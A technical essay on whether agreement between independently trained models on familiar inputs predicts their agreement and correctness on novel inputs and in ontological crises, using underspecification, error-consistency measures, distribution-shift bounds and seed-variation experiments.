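# Whether agreement between models on familiar inputs predicts agreement on novel cases

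## The inference from shared answers to shared concepts

Independently trained AI models often give the same outputs on ordinary data. Two image classifiers from different companies will both label a photograph of a cow "cow", and two language models will both complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". Many models also represent such inputs internally in similar ways. Some people who work on AI safety find this hopeful, because if separate systems arrive at the same concepts, those concepts may be stable features of the world that any capable system will find, and they may hold up in situations that no system has encountered before. An extreme example of such a situation is an ontological crisis, in which an agent replaces its picture of the world and can no longer apply goals that referred to the old one.

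### What a test on familiar data measures

To build a classifier, a developer collects inputs with their correct labels, such as photographs labelled with the animals they show. The developer then chooses a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and runs an algorithm that changes the weights step by step to reduce the average error on the examples. A random number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the random order of the examples, so a different seed produces a different model. A large network can reach a low error by memorising the training examples, so the developer sets aside a random part of the data before training and measures the finished model's accuracy on that held-out part.

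Held-out examples are chosen at random, so they come from the same probability distribution as the training data. Inputs from that distribution are the model's familiar inputs, and the held-out score estimates its average performance on more of them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the held-out test as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract does not cover novel inputs, which come from some other distribution. If a kind of picture never occurs in the training distribution, a model could get every such picture wrong without lowering its held-out score.

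Cows and camels supply the usual illustration. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a photograph collection in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on it fails on cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use a stricter version, in which the cows come with grass and the camels with sand. Two quite different classifiers then reach perfect accuracy:

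| Photograph | Classifier A (goes by the animal) | Classifier B (goes by the background) |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow |

Only the top two rows occur in the data, and there A and B agree on every picture. Even a million more held-out photographs would not tell them apart, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, models that are all near-optimal on a distribution make nearly identical predictions on it by definition. Distinguishing A from B takes a case outside the data, and one labelled picture of a cow in a desert is enough.

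An ordinary held-out test fails completely only when the two cues always occur together in the data. If only 80% of the cows stood in pastures, classifier B would mislabel a fifth of the cows, and the test would expose it. D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for the general condition in which many models do about equally well on familiar inputs but behave differently elsewhere. A procedure that selects a model only by its familiar performance then returns an arbitrary one of them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, accuracy on familiar data is not a reliable way to choose a model for novel data. The problem has also reached policy discussion. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the finding that current evaluation techniques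 often fail to anticipate real-world performance.

### What an ontological crisis is

An agent's ontology is the set of entities and variables it uses to model the world, and its goals depend on that ontology. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) uses the standard example of a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips. The machine's utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, counts paperclips, so its world model has to contain paperclips.

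de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave the problem a formal shape. The agent starts with an ontology O₀, a set of possible states of the world, and a utility function U that assigns a number to each state in O₀. It then comes to regard another ontology, O₁, as the more accurate model. U assigns no number to any state in O₁. The new states do not score badly; they have no score at all, and the agent cannot plan until they do. What it needs is a map φ that takes each new state back to an old one, or to a probability distribution over old ones. The composite U ∘ φ ("translate, then score") is then a utility function on O₁. De Blanc proposes a way of computing such a map for small models, but the definition of the crisis does not depend on it.

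In one of de Blanc's examples, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its ontology defines by the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum ontology, in which the atoms that the goal depends on are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

In a second, simpler example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc thinks the right-hand end is still the most plausible target, but allows that the location one step short of it is a possible, if less plausible, alternative. Even in this simple case, the old goal does not strictly determine the new one. Two agents that had scored all four old states identically could map them onto the new states differently and walk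 to different locations.

A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's raw sensory inputs, which stay the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc objects that people who build agents care about changes in the world, and that a reward signal is only a proxy the agent may learn to manipulate.

### The argument in four premises

There is substantial evidence that models converge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) found that more capable models represent data in more similar ways. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2026) showed that a rotation and a change of scale let one language model use another's internal states. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) proved conditions under which separately trained models of one kind must learn the same representation. The measurements behind these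 results used typical data, including photographs of places, captions, and facts such as capital cities. The researcher Christopher Wolfram asks in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), "Who knows what would happen if you did some weirder dataset?"

EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world* (2026) describes the hope that followed, of advanced systems that converge on a shared and stable understanding of the world and so become easier to align with human aims. *An Ontology of Representations*, a LessWrong post that disputes the hope, puts its attraction well: if every capable learner finds the same structure, nobody has to translate between alien conceptual schemes, and interpreting an AI becomes a matter of reading a map that people already share. Applied to ontological crises, the reasoning runs:

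1. Independently trained models agree on familiar inputs.
2. They agree because they have learned the same concepts.
3. Models with the same concepts give the same verdicts on novel inputs.
4. The inputs that an agent meets in an ontological crisis are novel in a way that premise 3 covers.

Therefore the models' ontology will hold up in an ontological crisis.

Premise 1 is an observation, and it is false wherever models differ on ordinary material. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 language models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the best single model did so on only 90.5%. On about 8% of the questions, then, the best model was wrong and another was right. Premise 1 is close to true for easier material, and it is the least problematic of the four premises.

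Shared answers are weak evidence of shared concepts. Training pushes every model towards the same labels whatever concepts it uses, so models would be likely to agree on familiar inputs even if their concepts differed. Classifiers A and B agree perfectly on familiar photographs even though they have nothing in common but their outputs. Similar internal representations are better evidence, because training does not directly reward them. They are stronger evidence still when the models learned from different kinds of data and so could not have picked up the same quirks of one dataset. But *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems, found that networks with random, untrained weights scored higher on a standard similarity measure than trained ones did. Much of the measured similarity therefore came from the architecture rather than from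 learning.

Models can also share the wrong concept. Two copies of classifier B have both learned "green scene", so premise 2 is true of them, but neither reliably detects cows. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes the point more generally with an analogy from biology. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to move fast through water, but that shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which have none, look quite different. The essay argues that similar learners under similar pressures will likewise form similar abstractions, and that this does not show that the abstractions belong to the world rather than to that kind of learner. One reader replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are close to universal. If that is right, learners very different from today's neural networks should also converge, but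 the desert cow remains a problem as long as the data never separate the animal from its background.

Premise 3 depends on what "the same concept" means. If two models have the same concept only when they would classify every possible input alike, premise 3 is true by definition, but no amount of familiar data can establish premise 2. If matching on familiar inputs is enough, premise 2 follows easily, but premise 3 is then the claim that needs proof. The argument seems compelling mainly when a reader switches from one meaning to the other.

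Even if both models identify camels by the animal itself, one might rely on the hump and the other on the long neck, and they would then disagree about a llama. Image classifiers and people can also agree on familiar images but disagree on altered ones. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that ordinary classifiers label apples correctly, but that a change to the pixels too faint for a person to care about can make the output "toaster". The essay also describes a remedy from Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. An attack on these classifiers has to make changes that people recognise. To get a cloud labelled "mountain", for example, it adds a dark contour and turns the white pixels into snow. Concepts can therefore be made to match over a wider range of inputs, but here that took a deliberate design choice.

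Premise 4 deserves more attention than it has had. Agreement about how to label new cases is not agreement about φ. A classifier is a function on images and outputs some label for any image, including one of a cow in a desert, whereas de Blanc's utility function has no value on the new states. De Blanc also holds the agent's possible sensory inputs fixed while the ontology changes, so an ontological crisis need not involve any novel input. The same thermometer readings can keep arriving while the theory used to explain them changes from classical to quantum. A desert cow, on the other hand, is a novel input that changes no one's ontology. Novel inputs and ontological crises often occur together because unfamiliar surroundings are a good reason to revise a world model.

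Premise 4 holds only if the new ontology contains the old concept in exactly one acceptable form. Temperature shows how that can fail. *An Ontology of Representations* discusses the philosopher Lawrence Sklar's observation that temperature is mean kinetic energy in an ideal gas but something quite different in solids, radiation or quantum systems. An agent whose goal referred to moving atoms would have several candidates for what the goal now refers to. Defenders of convergence can answer that models trained on broad enough data would all choose the same one. The post replies that even all datasets combined contain only what people chose to measure, with instruments they designed, and so are a poor sample of whatever forces the next revision of physics.

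### Agreement with models, with people and with the facts

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that the models continue to agree with each other. The phrase "hold up" suggests more. Agreement between models, agreement with humans and correctness are three separate things. When two copies of classifier B are shown a cow in a desert, they agree with each other but disagree with any human onlooker, and they are wrong.

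Vision researchers have measured the gap between the first two kinds of agreement. They usually use error consistency, which scores how far two observers are right and wrong on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. A score of 0 means chance and 1 is the maximum. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen image networks with human observers and found that, in all three experiments, the networks' errors matched each other more closely than the humans' errors did. On sketches, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that most models cluster together in their errors whatever their design, and humans form a separate cluster, although a few models trained on hundreds of millions of images make the boundary less clear. On *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unfamiliar distortions, the consistency between models and humans was still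 only 0.15 to 0.45. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans* (2026) found that the human baseline also varies, since people's wrong answers matched each other much less under the most severe distortions than under milder ones.

Agreement is also an uncertain sign of truth. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models agree substantially even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. In the Colombian law benchmark, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) found that models from different companies share confident errors, and concludes that agreement across model families is not itself evidence of correctness. That conclusion is a little too strong, since the answer of a majority that is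 right on 84% of questions is some evidence, though far weaker than the agreement of 15 independent opinions would be.

On novel inputs, models can resemble each other because they have failed in the same way. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On structures very unlike the training data, nearly all the models collapsed onto a representation that carried little information. By a global measure, they were more alike on these structures than on familiar ones, because they had all lost the same detail.

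In an ontological crisis, it is harder to say what would make an answer correct. A zoologist can label a cow in a desert, but for the five-location corridor, de Blanc could appeal only to intuition about the goal's purpose. Even if a hundred agents all chose the same map, their agreement would not show that it was the one their designers would have wanted.

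## What agreement and novelty mean, and what can be proved about them

Agreement is a number, and it depends on which inputs one counts. Let F be the distribution of familiar inputs, and let f and g be two models. Their agreement over F is the probability that they give the same output on an input x from F:

Agr(f, g) = Pr[f(x) = g(x)], with x drawn from F

Disagreement between two models is one minus the probability that they give the same output. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use the same definition for any distribution and point out that measuring it takes no labels. A developer can run both models on unlabelled inputs and count the matches. Measuring accuracy requires labels because accuracy is a model's agreement with a perfect classifier.

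Two models' agreement over F can be very different from their agreement over a new distribution N. Classifier A, which classifies by the animal, and classifier B, which classifies by the background, agree on every familiar photograph but on none in a collection that has only cows on sand and camels on grass.

### Equal accuracy leaves agreement open

Suppose models f and g are each right on 90% of inputs. If their errors never fall on the same input, they disagree on 20% of inputs and agree on the other 80%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on 100%. Every value in between is possible, so equal accuracy does not determine how often two models agree.

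Two models with accuracies a and b agree on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs and at most 1 − |a − b|. For two models at 99%, the minimum is 98%. Two models that are highly accurate on familiar inputs must therefore agree on most of them, whatever concepts the models use. Two models at 50% could disagree on every input.

Some agreement also arises by chance. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of inputs and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With only two possible labels, two wrong answers must match, so the models agree on 82% of inputs. Observing 82% agreement would therefore not be evidence that the models resemble each other.

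### Error consistency and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Error consistency, the measure that vision researchers use to compare models with people, removes this chance component. *Beyond accuracy* defines it in three steps. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected overlap, c_exp, is what independent errors would produce:

c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

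Error consistency, written κ, is the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For two models that are each 90% accurate, the values are:

| How the errors fall | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 80% | −0.11 |
| Independently | 82% | 0 |
| Slightly more than half of them on the same inputs | 91% | 0.5 |
| Always on the same inputs | 100% | 1 |

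*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as a rate of copying. If two models are equally accurate, and the second copies the first's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the inputs and answers independently on the rest, κ equals the share copied. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that κ is also a rescaled covariance, which measures whether one observer tends to fail on the inputs that the other finds hard.

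The measure, κ, is undefined when both models are perfect and zero when exactly one of them is. A difference in accuracy also limits how high it can go. For a 90% model and a 60% model, κ cannot exceed 0.29, even if the better model fails only where the worse one does. κ is therefore poorly suited to familiar inputs, on which good models make few errors. It is also noisy in small samples. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 images the confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between humans and machines that earlier work had reported. When they reanalysed that work, they still found the general gap between humans and machines, but many of the differences between individual vision models were not statistically significant.

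Another problem arises when a task has more than two labels. Error consistency then counts two different wrong answers as a match, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. If one model labels an apple "toaster" and another labels it "lemon", c_obs goes up even though the outputs differ.

Even complete agreement would not show that two systems work in the same way. *Beyond accuracy* gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that follow different steps but return the same sorted list for every input. Similar errors are necessary for a shared strategy but do not establish one. Comparing strategies more directly requires looking inside the models, as measures of representational similarity are designed to do.

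Language models need a different measure, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Two models can favour the same token with very different confidence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole distributions. If the first model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the second gives it qᵢ, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A researcher compares two models over a distribution of prompts by averaging the divergence across prompts drawn from it.

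Two examples from Goel and colleagues show how this differs from counting matching answers. Suppose there are two options, and one model gives them 49% and 51% while the other gives them 51% and 49%. Their top answers differ, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If one model instead gives 99% and 1% and the other gives 51% and 49%, their top answers match but the divergence is 0.62. The measure also depends on direction, so swapping the second pair of models raises it to 1.57. It is infinite if the second model gives zero probability to a token that the first might produce. It also doesn't correct for accuracy, so two very good models will have a low divergence on easy prompts because both put nearly all the probability on the right token.

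### Why well-trained models agree on familiar inputs

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove that ordinary training can produce agreement without any coordination. They consider two models that predict a number and that learn from separate samples of the same distribution F. Disagreement here means the average squared difference between the two predictions over F. The proof compares both models with their midpoint m, an imaginary third model that outputs the average of their predictions. If "error" stands for mean squared error, then

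disagreement = 2 × (error of f + error of g − 2 × error of m)

Suppose the true value is 4 and the models predict 3 and 5. Each model has an error of 1 and the midpoint has an error of 0. The formula gives 4, which is the squared difference between 3 and 5. Averaging two models reduces the error only to the extent that their predictions differ, so if the midpoint's error is hardly lower than the models' errors, their predictions must be close together.

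The midpoint of two neural networks with n internal units each is itself a network with 2n units, because one can run the two side by side and average their outputs. It cannot do better than the best network of that size. Let R(n) be the lowest error that any network with n units can reach, and suppose that training brings both models within ε of it. Then

disagreement ≤ 4 × (R(n) − R(2n) + ε)

If the best error is 0.100 at size n and 0.099 at size 2n, and ε is 0.0005, the disagreement is at most 0.006. The two predictions then typically differ by at most about 0.08, which is modest if they range from 0 to 1.

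The models need not have similar weights, and even inaccurate models must agree if doubling their size would barely reduce their error. Error tends to fall along a power law as networks grow, so each doubling reduces it by less than the one before. Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for regression trees and for two common ways of combining many small models, and they suggest that the theorem may help explain the high agreement among large language models. The theorem's weak point is its assumption that training comes within a small ε of the best network of its size, which usually cannot be checked.

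This result weakens the inference from shared answers to shared concepts. The proof derives agreement from closeness to the optimum alone, without referring to the features the networks use. Classifiers A and B are both optimal on their photographs, so we would expect them to agree there. The theorem also averages only over F, so it places no limit on predictions for inputs that F never produces.

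### Grades of novelty

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift as any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in training and in testing. Only a change in the inputs can affect how often two trained models agree. If an email provider changes its definition of spam while the emails stay the same, two spam filters may both become less accurate, but they will agree exactly as often as before. Input shifts fall into several grades according to how much familiar data can reveal about them. The grade depends on w, the largest factor by which any input is more likely under the new distribution than under the familiar one.

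| Grade | Relation to the familiar distribution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted familiar cases | The same inputs in other proportions; w is small | Camels rise from 50% of the photographs to 80% (w = 1.6) |
| Rare cases | The inputs can occur in familiar data but seldom do; w is large | Cows on sand rise from one photograph in 10,000 to half of them (w = 5,000) |
| Cases outside the support | The familiar distribution gives the inputs probability zero; no finite w exists | Cows on sand appear, though the familiar distribution could never produce one |
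| Cases the input vocabulary cannot describe | No possible input records what is new | A real cow and a perfect fibreglass replica yield the same photograph |

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. The survey makes a related distinction between subpopulation shift and domain generalisation. In subpopulation shift, a group that was small in the training data becomes more important. In domain generalisation, the test data come from a domain that was left out of training, such as paintings for a model trained on photographs.

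A finite dataset does not show whether a missing case is rare or impossible. A developer who finds no desert cow among 10,000 pictures cannot tell whether F produces one in every million pictures or never produces one.

In the last grade, measured agreement can be perfect but useless. If a cow and its replica produce identical pixels, any deterministic classifier must give them the same label. If two such classifiers agree on both pictures, both are wrong about one of them. De Blanc's ontological crisis also belongs here because the old utility function is undefined on the new states. One can measure how much two utility functions agree over the old states, but no probability distribution over those states includes the new ones.

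### How far disagreement can grow

When w is finite, a short calculation limits the damage. Write F(x) and N(x) for the probabilities of an input x under the familiar and the new distribution. The disagreement under N is the sum of N(x) over all the inputs on which the two models differ. Since N(x) is never more than w × F(x), that sum is at most w times the sum of F(x) over the same inputs, so

disagreement under N ≤ w × disagreement under F

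Two models that disagree on 2% of familiar inputs will disagree on at most 10% of new ones if w = 5. If w = 50 the limit is 100%, which any two models satisfy.

The bound cannot be tightened without more information, because the inputs on which the models differ may be the ones that become more common under the new conditions. Suppose 4% of the familiar photographs were taken at night, and the models disagree on half of those and on no others, so they disagree on 2% overall. In a place where 20% of the photographs are taken at night, w is 5 and the models disagree on 10%, the most that the bound allows.

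Even if two models match on all of 1,000 random familiar inputs, a standard 95% confidence limit still allows a true disagreement rate of about 0.3% on such inputs. The limit for novel inputs is w times larger, so it is 15% for w = 50, and once w reaches about 330 it no longer rules out any amount of disagreement. The anchoring theorem's limit on squared differences is also multiplied by w, so 0.006 would become 0.03 for w = 5.

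Inputs outside the support need a separate term. If they make up a share q of the new inputs, and w now refers only to the rest, then

disagreement under N ≤ q + w × disagreement under F

The models might disagree on every input in that share, so the bound includes all of q. With 2% disagreement on familiar inputs, w = 5 and q = 3%, the bound is 13%. Classifiers A and B never disagree on familiar inputs, so their disagreement there stays at zero however those inputs are reweighted. If 3% of the new pictures show cows on sand or camels on grass, A and B disagree on exactly 3% of the new pictures. Better agreement on familiar inputs reduces the second term but does not change q.

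A bound based on w is fragile, since a single picture that becomes a thousand times more likely pushes w to a thousand. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compare the distributions more coarsely. They start from a class H of classifiers with two possible outputs, for example all those that a certain network design can express. Any two classifiers in H differ on some set of inputs. For each pair, one can ask how probable that set is under F and how probable it is under N. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest gap between these two probabilities over all pairs in H, so it runs from 0 to 2. For any f and g in H it follows that

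|disagreement under N − disagreement under F| ≤ ½ × HΔH-divergence

The proof takes one line, because f and g are among the pairs that the largest gap covers.

The advantage of this quantity is that unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it, provided that H is not too flexible. The estimate comes from training a classifier to tell familiar inputs from new ones. Each candidate classifier separates the inputs on which two models in H disagree from those on which they agree. If the best candidate does little better than guessing, the divergence is small. Finding the best one is computationally intractable for most choices of H, so practical estimates are approximate.

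The bound is not very informative for large shifts. If H contains both A and B, and the new collection has only cows on sand and camels on grass, their disagreement rises from 0 to 100%, the divergence is 2, and the bound allows any level of disagreement. Baek and colleagues note that bounds of this kind become looser as the shift grows and do not capture the trends seen in experiments.

The estimate also requires a sample from N, and someone who has one can run f and g on it and measure their agreement directly. The theorem is more useful for models that do not exist yet, because it covers every pair in H at once. Ben-David and colleagues also use it to bound a model's error on new inputs, but they have to add the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H achieves on the two distributions. Estimating that term requires labels from the new distribution, so correctness on new inputs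 is harder to guarantee than agreement.

### Merging of opinions

All these bounds concern models that have finished learning. If the models kept learning from the same evidence, any remaining disagreement might disappear. The strongest support for this idea is a theorem that the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives a modern proof.

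Two forecasters watch the same endless stream of observations. The first starts with a prior P and the second with a prior Q, each of which gives a probability for every event the stream might contain, and both update by Bayes' rule. The theorem requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with probability 1 under Q, the two forecasts merge, meaning that the largest difference between their updated probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, both forecasters assign probability 1 to merging.

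QuantEcon simulates the process with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One forecaster starts out expecting heads on 11% of flips, and the other on 89%. After 600 flips, both forecasts for the next flip are close to the truth, and the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

The theorem does not cover this coin. Its "with probability 1" is measured by a forecaster's own prior, and the actual world may be one of the exceptions. Both forecasters spread their belief smoothly over all possible biases, so each gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. A different theorem explains why they merge here.

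Without absolute continuity, merging can fail completely. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both consider every finite series of flips possible, but no finite amount of data will change either forecaster's belief about the long-run frequency. *Compatible Measures and Merging* proves that a weaker kind of merging, limited to events in the near future, can occur in many cases where absolute continuity fails.

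Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the stream that the forecasters observe. Suppose they receive daily temperatures from a valley and have the same beliefs about those readings, but one thinks the nearby summit is freezing and the other thinks it is warm. If they never receive a summit reading, they will always agree about the valley readings and never resolve their disagreement about the summit.

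Little changes if a summit reading is merely very unlikely. If both forecasters give it a one-in-a-million chance and agree about everything else, their probabilities for any future event differ by at most one in a million, so they are almost identical by the theorem's measure. If the reading does arrive, they may still make opposite predictions about what it shows. This is the problem of a large w again, since conditioning on a one-in-a-million event makes some inputs a million times more likely.

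Game theory has a similar result. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider players in an infinitely repeated game who start with beliefs about each other's strategies. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used, players who update them by Bayes' rule eventually predict future play accurately. But if a threat deters everyone, the game produces no evidence about whether the player who made it would have carried it out.

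The theorem also assumes ideal Bayesian reasoners who see the same observations, whereas trained networks are not exact Bayesian reasoners and often learn from different samples.

### No free lunch and inductive bias

We can infer the answer to an unobserved case from observed ones only if we assume something that connects them. The computer scientist David Wolpert made this precise in 1996 with a no-free-lunch theorem. All learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside the training set when that error is averaged over all possible rules for labelling the inputs, with equal weight on each rule.

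Suppose, for example, that there are two labels and three inputs that are not in the training data. The training data are compatible with all eight ways of labelling these inputs. Whatever a learner predicts, it gets all three right under one labelling, two right under three labellings, one right under three and none right under the last. Every learner therefore averages 1.5 out of 3 across the eight labellings, including one that agrees with a sensible learner on every training input and disagrees with it on every other input.

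Inputs outside the training set include familiar ones as well as novel ones, since almost every new photograph of a cow on grass is missing from the training set. A held-out test can detect errors on these familiar inputs, whatever the true rule is, and would immediately expose the perverse learner. It can't detect errors on inputs that F never produces.

The usual objection to the theorem is that equal weights describe the world poorly, because most possible labelling rules are patternless, unlike the ones people care about. The objection is correct, and machine learning works only because the rules people care about have patterns. But the objection replaces the equal weights with an assumption about which rules are likely, and that assumption does not come from the training data. Researchers who study distribution shift accept the same point. Baek and colleagues state that, without assumptions,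 no method of estimating accuracy can work for every shift, and Yu and colleagues hold that no model can generalise to a test distribution that has no resemblance to the training distribution.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. It can come from the network's design, its initialization or the training algorithm. Classifiers A and B fit the photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand equally well, so a training procedure that reliably returns B does so because of its inductive bias.

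Any prediction about how models will treat truly novel inputs therefore has to rest on their inductive bias. To expect two models to agree on such inputs, we need reason to think that their training favours the same rules. Agreement on familiar inputs is not enough, since A and B agree on all of those and still differ on novel ones. To expect the models to be right as well, we must also think that the rules they favour hold in the new situation.

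## Equally accurate models that part ways on new inputs

Classifiers A and B are invented, and a real training procedure might have an inductive bias strong enough to produce the same rule every time. Researchers can test this by training one design many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and comparing the models on novel inputs. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019 and 2020, when models were much smaller than they are now. In several of them, models with almost identical accuracy on familiar inputs behaved very differently on novel ones. Later work showed that much of the variation between seeds on familiar data is test noise, but that more of the variation on shifted data reflects real differences between the models.

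### Underspecification and structural failure

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification as a property of a training procedure rather than of a single model. For a fixed network design and training data, the near-optimal set contains all the models the procedure could return whose error on familiar inputs is close to the lowest possible. If the set contains many models, the procedure is underspecified, and something arbitrary, such as the seed, determines which one the developer gets.

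A structural failure is different, because using the wrong rule improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which marked the lesions that doctors had judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show, so the ink adds information. Retraining with another seed would not help, because any model that scored as well as possible on such photographs would rely on the ink and do worse on unmarked lesions.

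Photographs of cows and camels could lead to either problem. If every picture shows the animal clearly, the animal alone is enough for perfect accuracy. Classifiers A and B are then both near-optimal, and the seed may determine which one training produces. But if many pictures are too blurred to show the animal, a model gains accuracy by using the background, and classifier A is no longer near-optimal. All the near-optimal models would then label a blurred cow in a desert "camel". Because they would all make the same mistake, comparing models trained with different seeds can expose underspecification but not a structural failure.

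### Two epidemics that start alike

Underspecification does not require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The model has two parameters. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. The number of infected people grows at the daily rate

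β × (susceptible share of the population) − 1/D

At the beginning nearly everyone is susceptible, so the growth rate is β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not the two parameters separately. Suppose that ten people in a population of one million are infected, and that the number grows at a rate of 0.2 per day, which doubles it about every three and a half days. Many pairs of values fit, including these two:

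| | Long infection | Short infection |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Duration D | 10 days | 1 day |
| Early growth rate, β − 1/D | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People infected on day 20 | about 545 | about 536 |
| R = βD | 3 | 1.2 |
| Infected share at the peak | 30% | 1.5% |

R is the number of people whom one infected person infects in total while nearly everyone is susceptible. Infections stop growing when the growth rate reaches zero, which happens when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R. The model's equations imply that a share (ln R)/R of the population has recovered by then. Everyone else is infected, so the infected share at the peak is

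1 − 1/R − (ln R)/R = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

This is 30% for R = 3, or 300,000 people infected at once, and 1.5% for R = 1.2, or about 15,000. A hospital planner with only the first 20 days of data could not choose between these forecasts, because real case counts are far too noisy to reveal a difference of nine infections on day 20.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the epidemic model itself, so an unrealistic model cannot explain the wrong forecasts. They fitted the parameters by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step, and the forecast depended on the initial guess for D. In practice, epidemiologists add information from outside the case counts, such as how long patients stay infectious. If they know that D is ten days, β has to be 0.3. Similarly, one labelled photograph of a cow in a desert is enough to choose between classifiers A and B.

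### Image classifiers that differ only in their seed

To find out whether large networks have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues retrained several of them with different seeds. They checked that the copies did about equally well on familiar data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to show differences that an ordinary held-out test does not. If the copies differ, the procedure is underspecified, but agreement doesn't rule this out, because retraining samples only a few of the near-optimal models and others might behave differently.

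The largest of these experiments used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, by continuing its training on data for a particular task. The BiT copies averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points.

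One stress test used degraded ImageNet photographs. On heavily pixelated ones, the ResNet copies averaged 19.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times that on ordinary photographs. On brightened ones, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on degraded ones.

The other stress test was ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. It covers 113 of the ImageNet classes. Here D'Amour and colleagues also counted how often two copies gave different labels to the same picture:

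| | 50 ResNet-50 copies | 30 BiT copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Disagreement on ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Disagreement on ImageNet, only the 113 shared classes | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Disagreement on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The fairest comparison uses the shared classes, on which the models agreed less often even in familiar photographs. For these classes, ResNet copies disagreed about twice as often on ObjectNet as on familiar photographs, and BiT copies nearly three times as often. More data and a larger network made the copies agree more often on both sets of photographs, but they still agreed less often on ObjectNet than their agreement on familiar photographs would suggest.

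The copies' accuracies on ObjectNet varied little, with standard deviations of 0.2 points for ResNet and 0.5 for BiT. Two ResNet copies could therefore have almost the same accuracy on these novel photographs and still disagree on half of them. Comparing accuracies, even on ObjectNet, would have missed most of this disagreement.

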